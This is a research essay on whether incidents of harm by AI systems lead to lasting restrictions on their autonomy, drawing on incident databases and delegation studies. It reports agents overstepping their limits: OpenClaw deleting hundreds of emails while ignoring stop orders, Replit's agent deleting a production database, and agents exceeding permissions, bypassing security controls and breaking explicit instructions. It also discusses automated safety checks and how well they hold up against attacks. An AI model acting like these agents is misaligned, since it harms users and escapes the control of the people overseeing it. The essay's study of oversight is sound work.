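# Do Harmful Incidents Lead to Lasting Limits on AI Autonomy?

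## What is in dispute, and what would count as a lasting brake?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps, such as running commands or sending messages, with limited supervision. People use agents to write and run software, manage mail and make purchases. They rely on other AI systems in similar ways. Lawyers file text that chatbots drafted, and driverless cars carry passengers. Sometimes a system gets more freedom than it can handle and does harm. Its owner, its maker, a court or a regulator may then restrict it. People disagree about how substantial these restrictions are and, above all, whether they last.

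In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her real inbox after weeks of successful trials on a test inbox. She told the agent, which runs on the user's own computer, to suggest what to archive or delete but to do nothing until she said so. In a post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Yue explained that the size of the real inbox triggered compaction, a step in which agent software condenses the earlier part of a conversation so that the model can keep working. The condensed version left out her instruction, and the agent started deleting emails. It ignored three orders to stop that Yue typed from her phone, and she had to run to the computer to shut it down. By then it had removed hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Yue called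 it a "rookie mistake" (Goldman 2026) and blamed overconfidence after weeks of success.

### Terms

Autonomy means how much a system may do without a person approving or checking it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same measure, which is how much an agent completes between the points at which its user is involved. The paper studies 695 incidents, including the deletion of a company's production database by Replit's coding agent. It stresses that the deployment determines how much the agent does between those points, so the same model on the same task can fail differently under different settings. By this measure, Yue's agent had more autonomy than she thought. She believed she had added an approval step, a point at which an agent must wait for a person's consent before acting. But the step was only a sentence in the agent's conversation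 history, and nothing else stopped the agent from deleting mail.

Agents with less autonomy still fail. Wang and colleagues sorted their incidents into twelve kinds of failure and found every kind at both low and high autonomy. Some high-autonomy incidents harmed people who had never used the agent, and some caused harm that nobody could undo.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task. Because users instruct agents in loose everyday language, they also give the agent much discretion over how to do the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also requires responsibility, accountability, clear boundaries and some means of establishing trust. Over-delegation is giving a system more autonomy than its reliability warrants for the task at hand. Because this depends on the task, running OpenClaw on a real inbox was over-delegation, even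 though trying the same agent on a disposable inbox was sensible.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body that runs a public monitor of AI accidents, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a "hazard". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) applies both terms to agents. For studying how people react, a wider definition of an incident works better, as an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. This is because a company may respond to a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, as strongly as to an actual loss.

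A tightening is a change after an incident that reduces what a system may do unchecked. Apologies and bug fixes do not qualify. For example, OpenClaw's developers included a fix in a test version dated the day after Yue's post. The release notes (OpenClaw, 2026) list new phrases that halt the agent, including two that match what Yue had typed: "stop openclaw" with any number of exclamation marks, and an exact "do not do that". Tom's Hardware noted that readers had already told her a plain "stop" would have worked. The change is useful, but the agent is still free to delete as much mail as before.

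### Two claims

The pessimistic claim is that caution does not limit how much people delegate to AI agents. On this view, users already delegate more than the agents' reliability warrants, and they continue because checking is tedious and the agents are nearly always right. If caution did affect behavior, it should show in how people use approval steps.

The best numbers on whether human approval works as a safeguard come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users to approve each action. Users approve 97% of these prompts, but that figure alone proves little, since most of the commands are harmless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers swapped one prompt for a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.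 Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Outside the experiment, a quarter of interactive sessions start with the approval steps switched off. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, and the testers had less reason to look closely because they were working on code that was not theirs. Even so, a refusal rate of about one in seven is hard to reconcile with the idea that human approval is a working safeguard.

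*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains why vigilance decays even in people who mean to keep it up. Repeated prompts cause approval fatigue, and automation bias leads people to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. People who stop doing a task also lose the skill they need to judge it, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. If this is right, an approval step that a company restores after an accident will weaken just as the old one did.

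The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the phrase "normalization of deviance" for what happens when an organisation gets away with breaking its safety rules and slowly comes to treat the breach as normal. The security researcher Johann Rehberger applies the phrase to AI. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he argues that vendors and companies lower their guard or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison admits that he also runs coding agents with practically full control of his machine, and concludes each time nothing breaks that it must be fine.

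*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that people will hand over more decisions as AI improves, because anyone who insists on deciding alone gives up a better result. If so, each new model increases what people give up by being cautious, while their memory of any one accident fades.

Survey evidence loosely fits the pessimistic claim. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 53% of organisations reported that agents had exceeded their intended permissions, and 47% reported a security incident involving an agent within a year. Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, commissioned the survey. Anthropic found that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Frequent problems and growing use are consistent with caution having no effect,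 but also with caution slowing growth that would otherwise be faster.

None of these writers states the claim in its absolute form. Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies, including deliberate friction and rotating the people who supervise. Rehberger's account is even compatible with the opposite view, since if people relax because nothing bad has happened, something bad might make them cautious again. Willison expects coding agents to have a "Challenger disaster", a reference to the space shuttle lost in 1986.

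The rival claim is that the brake comes from the consequences of harm, which is compatible with nearly everything above about day-to-day vigilance. On this view, customers leave, regulators withdraw permits, courts impose costs, and the companies that survive give their machines less autonomy. A reactive brake is a limit on autonomy that people impose only after harm has occurred. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to holding this view, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that human review of every action tends to turn into rubber-stamping or lose out to a less safe competitor. Yet they call the risks of handing whole tasks to AI "a natural check against ceding too much control". They expect this check to come mostly from market forces, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth buying,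 and they want regulation to strengthen the effect.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is the driverless-car industry, where Cruise fell behind Waymo after losing its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think poor safety caused these commercial failures. Four companies are a small sample, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge exceptions: an arms race might override the usual incentives, and a firm could be so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation. They also set military AI aside. The commercial check they describe could work before an accident, because a company can foresee the losses. Their position is therefore broader than the claim that caution works only after harm.

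Psychology offers some support at the level of the individual. *Algorithm aversion* is people's tendency to use a system less after they see it make even small errors, and *Choose Your Agent* (2026) lists it among the reasons people turn down help from AI. For companies, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which had been producing "undressed" images of women and girls. Ahmed writes that xAI changed course only under the threat of government action.

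Some findings fit neither claim well, because they show people being cautious before any harm occurs. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its individual prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, which suggests that people do exercise judgement when the question is worth their attention. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) gave an agent wide latitude on low-stakes work but insisted on confirming anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of 448 developers, found that they set separate limits on what AI may do and what it may decide. It also warns that the default settings of their tools could change those limits with each release.

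Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, in real use, new users turn on full auto-approve, the setting that lets an agent act without approval steps, in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. It also claims there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. This claim deserves some suspicion because Anthropic sells the agents, and because one comparison it offers is with tasks that a model completes only half the time, which is a poor standard for leaving it unsupervised.

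So people are careful some of the time, and both claims are too strong when stated without exceptions. The remaining dispute is narrower. It concerns whether an incident reduces how much people let a system do, and if so, by how much and for how long. The same question is central to the debate over warning shots, which are incidents serious enough to reveal a larger danger while there is still time to act on it.

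### Five tests of a lasting brake

A company that announces new safeguards after an accident may have changed a lot or almost nothing. Tighter limits count as a lasting brake only if they pass five tests.

1. It reduces what the system may do unchecked. OpenClaw's longer list of stop phrases fails here. Taking away the agent's permission to delete mail would pass. A new approval prompt is a borderline case, because it adds a check on paper, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that by the fiftieth prompt hardly anyone is performing it.

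2. Someone can enforce it. After the deletions, Yue's agent generated an apology and, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, stored a "hard rule" in its own memory: show the plan, get explicit approval, then act. The wording is strict, but it is one more instruction in text, and the agent had just failed to keep to the last one. A mail server that refuses delete commands is different, and so is an administrator who locks a setting or a regulator who can revoke a permit.

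3. It is still in force a year later. Twelve months is a convention, chosen to outlast the news coverage and several product releases. Defaults can move faster than that. In February 2026 Claude Code still asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings, and by August Anthropic had announced an automated check in its place. No accident lay behind either setting, so this was not a case of a company backsliding after an incident. It does give an idea of how long a default lives. A limit that gives way to another of equal strength still passes.

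4. Use does not simply move to a looser product. People who find a restricted agent annoying may switch to a competitor, or to a laxer setting of the same tool. Anthropic reports that the software company Gusto adopted the automated check because tiresome prompts were driving its engineers to bypass permissions altogether.

5. Autonomy ends lower than it would have been without the incident. This is the hardest test to apply, since nobody observes the world in which the accident did not happen. An investigator needs a stand-in for it, such as the trend before the accident, or a similar product or place that had none.

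Under the fifth test, an accident can count as a brake even if autonomy still rises. For example, the time agents work alone might have doubled without the accident but grown by only 50% because of it.

A rise in autonomy can also be warranted. Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. In the experiment where people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, the automated check that replaced the approval prompts blocked 89%. Removing a person from each decision increases autonomy by definition, but the check may well reduce over-delegation. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked the check and Anthropic strengthened it, it still missed 7% of the attacks in a deliberately hostile test set. Anthropic continues to advise people to review high-stakes changes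 to live systems themselves.

A bug fix counts as a tightening only if it reduces what the agent may do on its own. Over-delegation means giving an agent more autonomy than its reliability justifies, and a fix can reduce it just by making the agent more reliable. That may be the best outcome for the user, but it isn't evidence that anyone has become more cautious, and a user who trusts the repaired agent may give it a bigger job next time.

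### An illustrative model

A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how a brake can work and still look like a failure. The model treats autonomy as a single quantity that grows at a logarithmic rate *g* per month. An incident every *T* months cuts autonomy by a fraction *c*, but some of that cut then wears off. The kept share, *k*, is the fraction of the cut still in force when the next incident occurs.

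Over one interval, growth multiplies autonomy by e^(*gT*). The incident takes away a fraction *c*, people restore (1 − *k*)*c* of it, and the lasting effect is to multiply by 1 − *kc*. Taking logarithms, growth per interval is

*gT* + ln(1 − *kc*).

With *g* = 0.05, *T* = 6 and *c* = 0.3, so that an incident every half-year cuts autonomy by 30%, the results are these:

| Kept share *k* | Change per six-month interval | Change after two years |
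|---|---|---|
| 0 | +35% | +232% |
| 0.5 | +15% | +73% |
| 1 | −6% | −20% |

Autonomy stops growing when *kc* equals 1 − e^(−*gT*), which here means *k* ≈ 0.86. People would have to keep about 86% of every cut just to prevent growth.

In the middle row, autonomy rises by 73% in two years, through four incidents and four rounds of restrictions. That is 48% lower than it would be with no brake, and autonomy takes about 30 months to double instead of 14. A brake can therefore slow growth a good deal without stopping it, though an observer who saw only the rise would probably conclude that the restrictions had been for show. In the model, the pessimistic claim is that *c* or *k* is close to zero, and the rival claim needs both to be well above zero.

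The brake works only after harm, so it weakens when incidents are rarer. If incidents come once a year and everything else stays the same, autonomy grows by 28% a year even when people keep every cut in full.

Estimates of how fast autonomy grows depend on what is measured. Anthropic timed how long Claude Code works before it stops. The longest one in a thousand stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. That is a rate near 0.2 a month, four times the one assumed above. At that pace, autonomy would still more than double between incidents with a 30% cut every six months, even if none of the cut were reversed. But the figure slipped after mid-January 2026, and the median stretch stayed at around 45 seconds throughout. An incident may also change the growth rate. People might extend an agent's powers more slowly afterwards, which would make the brake stronger than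 the cut alone suggests, or faster once a repair has restored their trust.

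## How often does anything change after an AI system does harm?

The party responsible makes a public statement after about half of recorded AI incidents. Documented changes to the system's design are about a fifth as common. These figures come from one of two large studies of public incident databases, in which editors and volunteers collect news reports of harm. The databases are the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository and the AI Incident Database, which a nonprofit runs on the model of aviation safety registries.

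### Statements, fixes and withdrawals

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied what people did after the incidents in the 1,060 complete entries that AIAAIC had received before December 2024. They identified ten kinds of response in a sample of 200 entries, then used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, to look for each kind in every entry and the news articles it links to. One incident could have several responses.

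| Response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by the party responsible | 541 | 51.0% |
| Investigation | 357 | 33.7% |
| Lawsuit | 176 | 16.6% |
| Content removal or product recall | 121 | 11.4% |
| Fine, ban, dismissal or other penalty | 114 | 10.8% |
| Design change | 112 | 10.6% |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9.0% |
| Change of law or policy | 79 | 7.5% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6.1% |
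| Discontinued product or feature | 47 | 4.4% |

Xiao and colleagues also report that 28% of incidents led to "reform". That figure appears to include content removals and recalls, which the paper's summary table lists under reform. Design changes, discontinued products and changes of law or policy account for at most 238 incidents, or 22.5%, so only removals and recalls can make up the difference. But the text discusses removals and recalls under "remedy", with fines and compensation, and the paper later gives a figure of 22% for structural change.

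Many removals after an AI system does harm leave the system as it was. For example, companies took personal images of Australian children out of their training data, which did not reduce what a system could do unchecked. Tesla did reduce this when it recalled about 50,000 vehicles and discontinued a driving mode called "Assertive".

The other categories are just as mixed. LinkedIn's design change made its name-prediction algorithm less biased against women. TikTok's policy change included a Dutch version of its privacy policy. The video company Synthesia, by contrast, limited some content to verified business customers and banned topics such as politics and race. Some restrictions are not classed as reforms. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission's five-year ban on facial recognition at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid counts as a penalty. The share of incidents that led to tighter restrictions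 is probably well below 28%, but Xiao and colleagues did not count these separately.

The coding adds some error. Human coders checked the model on 20 incidents for each kind of response, and it was right 87% of the time overall and 80% of the time for design changes. Because design changes are rare, missing even a small share of them across all incidents would noticeably affect the count. If the model overlooked a design change in one of every twenty remaining incidents, the true number would be about 160 instead of 112. False positives would make the true number lower.

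The definition of a response affects the count more than the coding does. When the same researchers looked for any "substantial" action, including refunds, staffing changes and investigations with consequences, they found one in 671 incidents, or 63%. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) found "mitigation actions" in about 6,900 of 9,705 news articles, or 71%. They counted articles, so a widely reported incident weighs more, and their categories include lawsuits and even denial of responsibility. From a single article about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, their model extracted nine actions, including an apology and YouTube's decision to use machine learning to find the worst content, which expanded the role of automation.

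The two papers also give different accounts of what Air Canada did after its chatbot misinformed a customer. Xiao and colleagues write that the airline promised to update the system, while Popchanovska and colleagues write that it suspended the chatbot.

### What stopped the system, if anything did

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines whether anything interrupted the AI system in incidents listed in the AI Incident Database as of May 2026. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded 1,400 incidents without seeing each other's answers. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, settled disagreements personally or by rules set in advance, and recorded a stop where doubt remained. Perez then dropped 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

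Nothing interrupted the system in 972 of these cases, or 80%. Resolving the doubtful cases the other way would raise the figure to about 86%. Institutions stopped the system in 209 of the other 241 cases. Companies and other private organisations halted systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a halt in 58 and courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. Built-in technical cut-offs stopped the system in the remaining 32. This fits the view that limits on AI come mainly from institutions, though institutions seldom intervened.

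Stops were more common for more autonomous systems. Besides software agents, Perez counts driverless cars and patrolling robots as agentic. The table below combines the published percentages and counts, and the figures for unused stops were calculated by subtraction.

| System | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
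| Non-agentic tool | 883 | 155 (18%) | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 (23%) | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 (32%) | 47 | 5 | 30 |

The rise from 18% to 32% remains after accounting for the type of harm. Perez suggests that institutions may be warier of autonomous machines, or that these machines may in fact be more dangerous, but says the evidence is not enough to tell which. Regulation may also contribute. Two-thirds of the agentic incidents involved physical harm, and many of the systems were vehicles, which often need a permit that a regulator can suspend. Most software agents need no permit. Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company frameworks for AI, and found that only seven had binding requirements on stopping. People may therefore stop misbehaving coding agents less often than misbehaving cars.

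For cases in which the system was not stopped, Perez asked whether stopping it would have been feasible. It was never impossible in principle. In 340 cases somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In another 506, legal authority was missing. For example, American courts used COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending, in bail and sentencing decisions. Critics documented its errors and racial skew for years, but the courts that heard the challenges let its use continue. In the remaining 126 cases, the necessary technology was missing. In the fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, for example, the car's cameras did not distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky.

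Agentic systems show the opposite pattern, with technology missing in 30 cases and legal authority in only five. Legal authority to order a halt is of little use if nobody can carry out the order in time. Of the 30 cases, 15 involved vehicles, eight robots and six software agents.

Of the 82 agentic incidents that nobody stopped, 47 (57%) were ones where the means to stop the system already existed, compared with 26% for non-agentic tools. Part of this gap comes from the coding rules, which makes it weaker support for the pessimistic claim that people can stop these systems and don't. Perez treated harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a case of missing legal authority, which lowers the share of unused stops among non-agentic tools. That rule also inflates the total of 506 legal gaps, and Claude's explanations cite it for 331 of them. The two models'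 classifications also differed in 273 of the 972 cases on whether a stop was available or merely possible. When no other rule settled the matter, Perez called it available.

The figures on autonomy are the least reliable. The models agreed in 80% of incidents on what stopped the system and in 60% on feasibility, but their agreement on the system's autonomy was weaker still. Perez re-examined the contested cases by hand and still advises caution. Perez also checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding in five.

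### What the two studies cannot measure

In 2016 a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then went back to its patrol. Within days the mall took its robots out of service. Perez records this as an incident with no stop, because the coding rules don't count a withdrawal after the harm is complete. Yet the withdrawal is the most important fact in the case for judging whether harm leads people to restrict AI. The rule also seems to be applied unevenly, since Uber's suspension of its road tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian does count. The 80% figure therefore measures how often nobody halted the system, as these rules define a halt. The share of incidents after which nobody restricted anything must be lower.

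A stop can also be short, but a count of stops treats it the same as a permanent withdrawal. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, citing a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. According to Perez, the company trained a filter against the bypass and had restored access worldwide by July 1, nineteen days after the order.

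Neither study checked later whether a change had lasted. In terms of the model above, they offer some evidence about how often people make a cut, a little about its size, and none about the kept share. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that companies have no obligation to keep a discontinued feature off the market, and that similar functions may return in modified form.

Changes that nobody publicises are missing as well. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' risk disclosures, found that the companies involved reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The AI Incident Database has tried to collect official responses since 2023, with little success. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 of its incidents and found that only 48 had a report tagged as a response. The researchers judged that 97% of the tagged reports did not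 meet the database's own definition, often because they recorded the reactions of victims, legislators or other outsiders. The few official responses, including Microsoft's blog post about its abusive chatbot Tay, expressed an intention to learn but did not explain what would change.

Companies probably make more small fixes than are recorded, but they have even less reason to announce that they have loosened a restriction. Better reporting might therefore reveal more tightened restrictions and also show that fewer of them last.

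Most entries also have little to do with AI agents. Wang and colleagues found their 695 incidents among 3,754 records in the two databases, using a definition broad enough to include a journalist's unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Incident reports rarely describe what actions an agent could take or when it needed approval, so the researchers could only classify autonomy as low or high. Only six of the 30 incidents with "agent" in the title appeared in both databases.

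*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) proposes a database with required fields for how an agent failed. Of the four existing collections it compares, only the AI Incident Database has a field for autonomy, and that field is optional. The paper avoids claims about how common failures are, citing NASA's warning that the voluntary aviation reports it collects cannot show the total number of incidents or a stable trend. The same caution applies to every percentage above, because each describes what journalists reported and editors chose to record.

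### When organisations give a system up

The most drastic response to harm is to abandon the system. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns to make an organisation stop developing or using an algorithm because of its harms. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms by the time the paper was written. The researchers chose varied, well-documented cases, so these figures don't show how often such campaigns succeed in general.

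Owners themselves decided to drop most of the abandoned systems, often after publicity. Oregon's human services department halted a four-year pilot of a tool for predicting child maltreatment two weeks after an Associated Press story about it. Legal action took much longer, often years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose care benefits an algorithm had cut worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts before they won a settlement.

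Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that organisations use to judge people, who may not know that an algorithm is involved. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were also easier to drop than algorithms built into a bureaucracy. When courts struck down programs that allocated care, officials had to quickly find another way to make the decisions. These two factors could have opposite effects for AI agents. Users see many of the agents' mistakes directly, which should lead to faster abandonment. But a company that has reorganised its work around agents, and perhaps let go of the people who used to do it, will find them hard to give up even after a serious accident.

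Giving up a system in one place may do little to reduce its use elsewhere. Palo Alto and Los Angeles both dropped PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will occur, but its maker still had contracts with dozens of American cities, many of them previously undisclosed. One month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the program, the company renamed itself Geolitica, and in 2023 SoundThinking, another police technology company, acquired its intellectual property. Johnson and colleagues count PredPol as abandoned because at least one customer gave it up, but this does not qualify as a limit on the technology under the test that use should not simply move elsewhere.

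Similarly, *Whose Risks Count?* points out that when a company fixes one failure in one system, the same kind of risk can remain in its other systems. The paper's examples of action after an incident include Meta's closure of Facebook's face recognition feature in November 2021. Meta closed it eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement, so legal cost may have mattered as much as the harm.

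### Repeat incidents

If the same system causes the same harm again, the first response was evidently not enough. The AI Incident Database categorizes such events as "variants", which *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes as events whose causes, harms and system closely resemble those of an earlier incident. Counting only separate incidents may therefore miss some repeats.

Even so, repeated incidents are easy to find. Richards and colleagues counted 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes and seven involving police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings. Detroit's police changed their rules on facial recognition only after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. They added safeguards but continued to defend the technology.

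A list of repeated failures cannot show whether a restriction reduced their number, because use of the system may have grown in the meantime. Finding out requires following the same system over time. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) does this on a very small scale, using a ledger of failures in one AI coding-agent setup. The ledger records the date, the fix and whether the same kind of failure had recurred by 15 October 2026. It separates written rules from technical fixes such as scripts and configuration changes, so it could show which kind holds up better. But a failure could count as not recurring after only seven days, while a restriction must survive a year to count as lasting. A failure may also not recur for reasons unrelated to the fix, such as a better model, so the ledger would also need to record whether each restriction was still in force.

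## Do people delegate less after an agent has failed them?

After a coding agent makes an obvious mistake, programmers seem to check its next piece of work more carefully, but this extra care may end after a single success. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) required 36 people to use an agent for six short programming tasks each, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one that visibly failed the automatic checks, and one with a hidden defect that passed them. In a billing task, for example, the faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

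When the hidden defect came right after the visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). The difference remains after adjusting for task difficulty, but the 11 cases came from only six people. Participants who met the hidden defect before that round's visible failure fixed 39%, and a rise from 39% to 50% could easily be chance, so most of the contrast comes from those six people's low rate. Fading caution would explain a return to about 39%, but not a drop to 9%. Skill may explain part of the gap, since beginners fixed 17% of hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

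Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had turned out. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% (10 of 36) to 51% (18 of 35). In both rounds they went beyond the required checks in about nine cases out of ten, but in the second round more of their checks tested something that could go wrong, and they understood the results better. One participant who had felt sure of all three solutions began to suspect a trap after learning that one had failed.

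That suspicion was correct, which makes the improvement hard to explain. People may have improved because the feedback made them careful, because they had practised, or because they had worked out that the tasks contained hidden faults. The experiment cannot separate these causes because no comparison group did both rounds without feedback. It also took place in one session and required participants to use the agent throughout, so it measures how well people check an agent's work but cannot show whether they would have delegated less to it.

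### Trust after an error

Older research suggested that errors seriously damage trust. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in a statistical forecaster faster than in a human one after seeing both make the same mistake. They often avoid the algorithm even after watching it do better than the human. The same researchers reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. Users of AI agents can rewrite the instructions, undo the work or stop the agent halfway, and this much greater control may be why failures put them off less. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), an interview-based study of developers' security habits, cites evidence that deliberate attempts to repair trust after an AI failure help restore it.

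People reacted modestly to errors in recent experiments with generative AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed. Participants then bid for the right to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

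Participants' bids fell by only 6 cents. Someone who expected the same failure rate to continue, and cared only about average winnings, would value the tool 20 cents less after five errors than after one (25 cents instead of 45). The comparison is rough, because participants wrote their own instructions for the new diagrams and could reasonably expect different results. Their bids were low from the start, so they were wary of the tool in general but not very sensitive to how often it failed.

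Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured the same sluggishness more directly. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated AI system that checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about images, with a different accuracy for each task. As participants saw its results, they adjusted their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would require. Their opinions also carried over between tasks. When someone's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. An agent that plans a trip badly could therefore make a person trust it slightly less to check grammar.

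People who are slow to change their beliefs about an agent lose less trust after a failure, but they should also be slow to regain it. If their extra care disappears after one correct task, a change in belief probably doesn't explain it. More likely, an error makes people check more carefully for a short time without much changing their opinion of the agent. The confidence ratings in *Looks Fine to Me* fit this explanation. On hidden-defect tasks, average confidence fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5 between the rounds, and participants who missed a defect gave a rating of 4 or 5 in 79% of cases.

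### What users change

The most useful evidence on failures outside the laboratory is the survey in *Babysitting AI Agents*. Each of the 73 participants, all frequent users of agents, received scenarios for five of 23 kinds of failure, ranging from excessive flattery to the bypassing of security controls. They said whether they had experienced each failure, how serious it was, and how likely they would be to delegate again. Of the 365 ratings, 187 came from people who had experienced the failure and 114 from people who had not but found it plausible.

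People who had lived through a failure rated it 0.6 points less serious on a five-point scale than people who had only imagined it, and they were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again. These figures control for the kind of failure and each person's tendency to give high or low ratings, but not for how bad the real event was. Someone whose agent once wasted an hour may have been thinking of that instead of the scenario. The researchers link the results to the description–experience gap, a finding from the psychology of risk that people give more weight to a danger they have read about than to the same danger when they have learned of it through experience.

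People who had experienced a failure also tended to propose rewriting the agent's instructions or checking its work more, while those who had only imagined one more often suggested cutting the agent's permissions. One participant discarded an agent's unwanted changes, redid the fix by hand, and now reviews every change before saving it. They called the failure "slightly serious" and were somewhat likely to delegate again.

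Most of these remedies would not be lasting limits on the agent's autonomy. A new instruction leaves the agent able to do everything it could before, as Summer Yue discovered with her inbox, and extra checking depends on attention, which tends to fade. Cutting permissions does limit the agent, but people who had actually experienced a failure were less inclined to do it.

Unauthorised actions are an important exception, and users seem to tolerate them less readily than poor work. When an agent had exceeded its authority, even users who had experienced it turned to permissions. Bypassing security controls put people off delegating more than other failures did, with an average willingness of 2.1 out of 5, although only 5 of the 17 people who rated it had seen it happen. The 20 students in *Assistant or Actor?* also regretted delegating when the agent acted without first showing them what it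 would do, even if they rated the result a success.

Most failures in ordinary use are also fairly mild. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to what an agent had done. It found 16,118, and about 90% of them led to extra work or lost trust but no irreversible damage. That percentage is approximate, because the model's severity ratings matched those of human experts in only 64% of a test sample. The most common complaint, in 38% of cases, was that the agent had broken an explicit instruction, which makes adding new instructions a questionable remedy, though a popular one. The study also found that problems tended to persist from one session to the next in the same project.

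### People who stop using agents

These surveys and logs are all subject to survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members who remain, because they cover people who still use agents. Someone who gave up on agents after losing a month of work would hardly have qualified for a survey of frequent users, and their logs would end when they quit.

As a hypothetical example, suppose people who keep using agents after a failure average 3.5 on the five-point scale of willingness to delegate, and those who quit would have answered 1. If 35% of people quit after the failure, counting their answers would eliminate the 0.87-point gap in *Babysitting AI Agents*.

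A 35% quit rate is implausible for everyday failures. Of the 17 people who rated the problem of agents agreeing too readily with users, 15 had experienced it, and if a third of users quit over each annoyance like this, few would remain to be surveyed. Such a rate is quite possible after a failure as serious as a deleted database. The survey therefore gives a fair picture of how people respond to irritations, but it is much less reliable on the severe failures that are most likely to lead to lasting limits.

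*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a small case study, avoids part of the problem by following the same people over time. Its four robotics developers were disappointed by a day with Claude Code, partly because they were not used to a text-only terminal. Their average wish to use AI fell from 4.5 to 3.75, a total of three points across four people. They did not reject the agent, and even used it to add or remove a comma. But the study included a second day, so they had little opportunity to quit.

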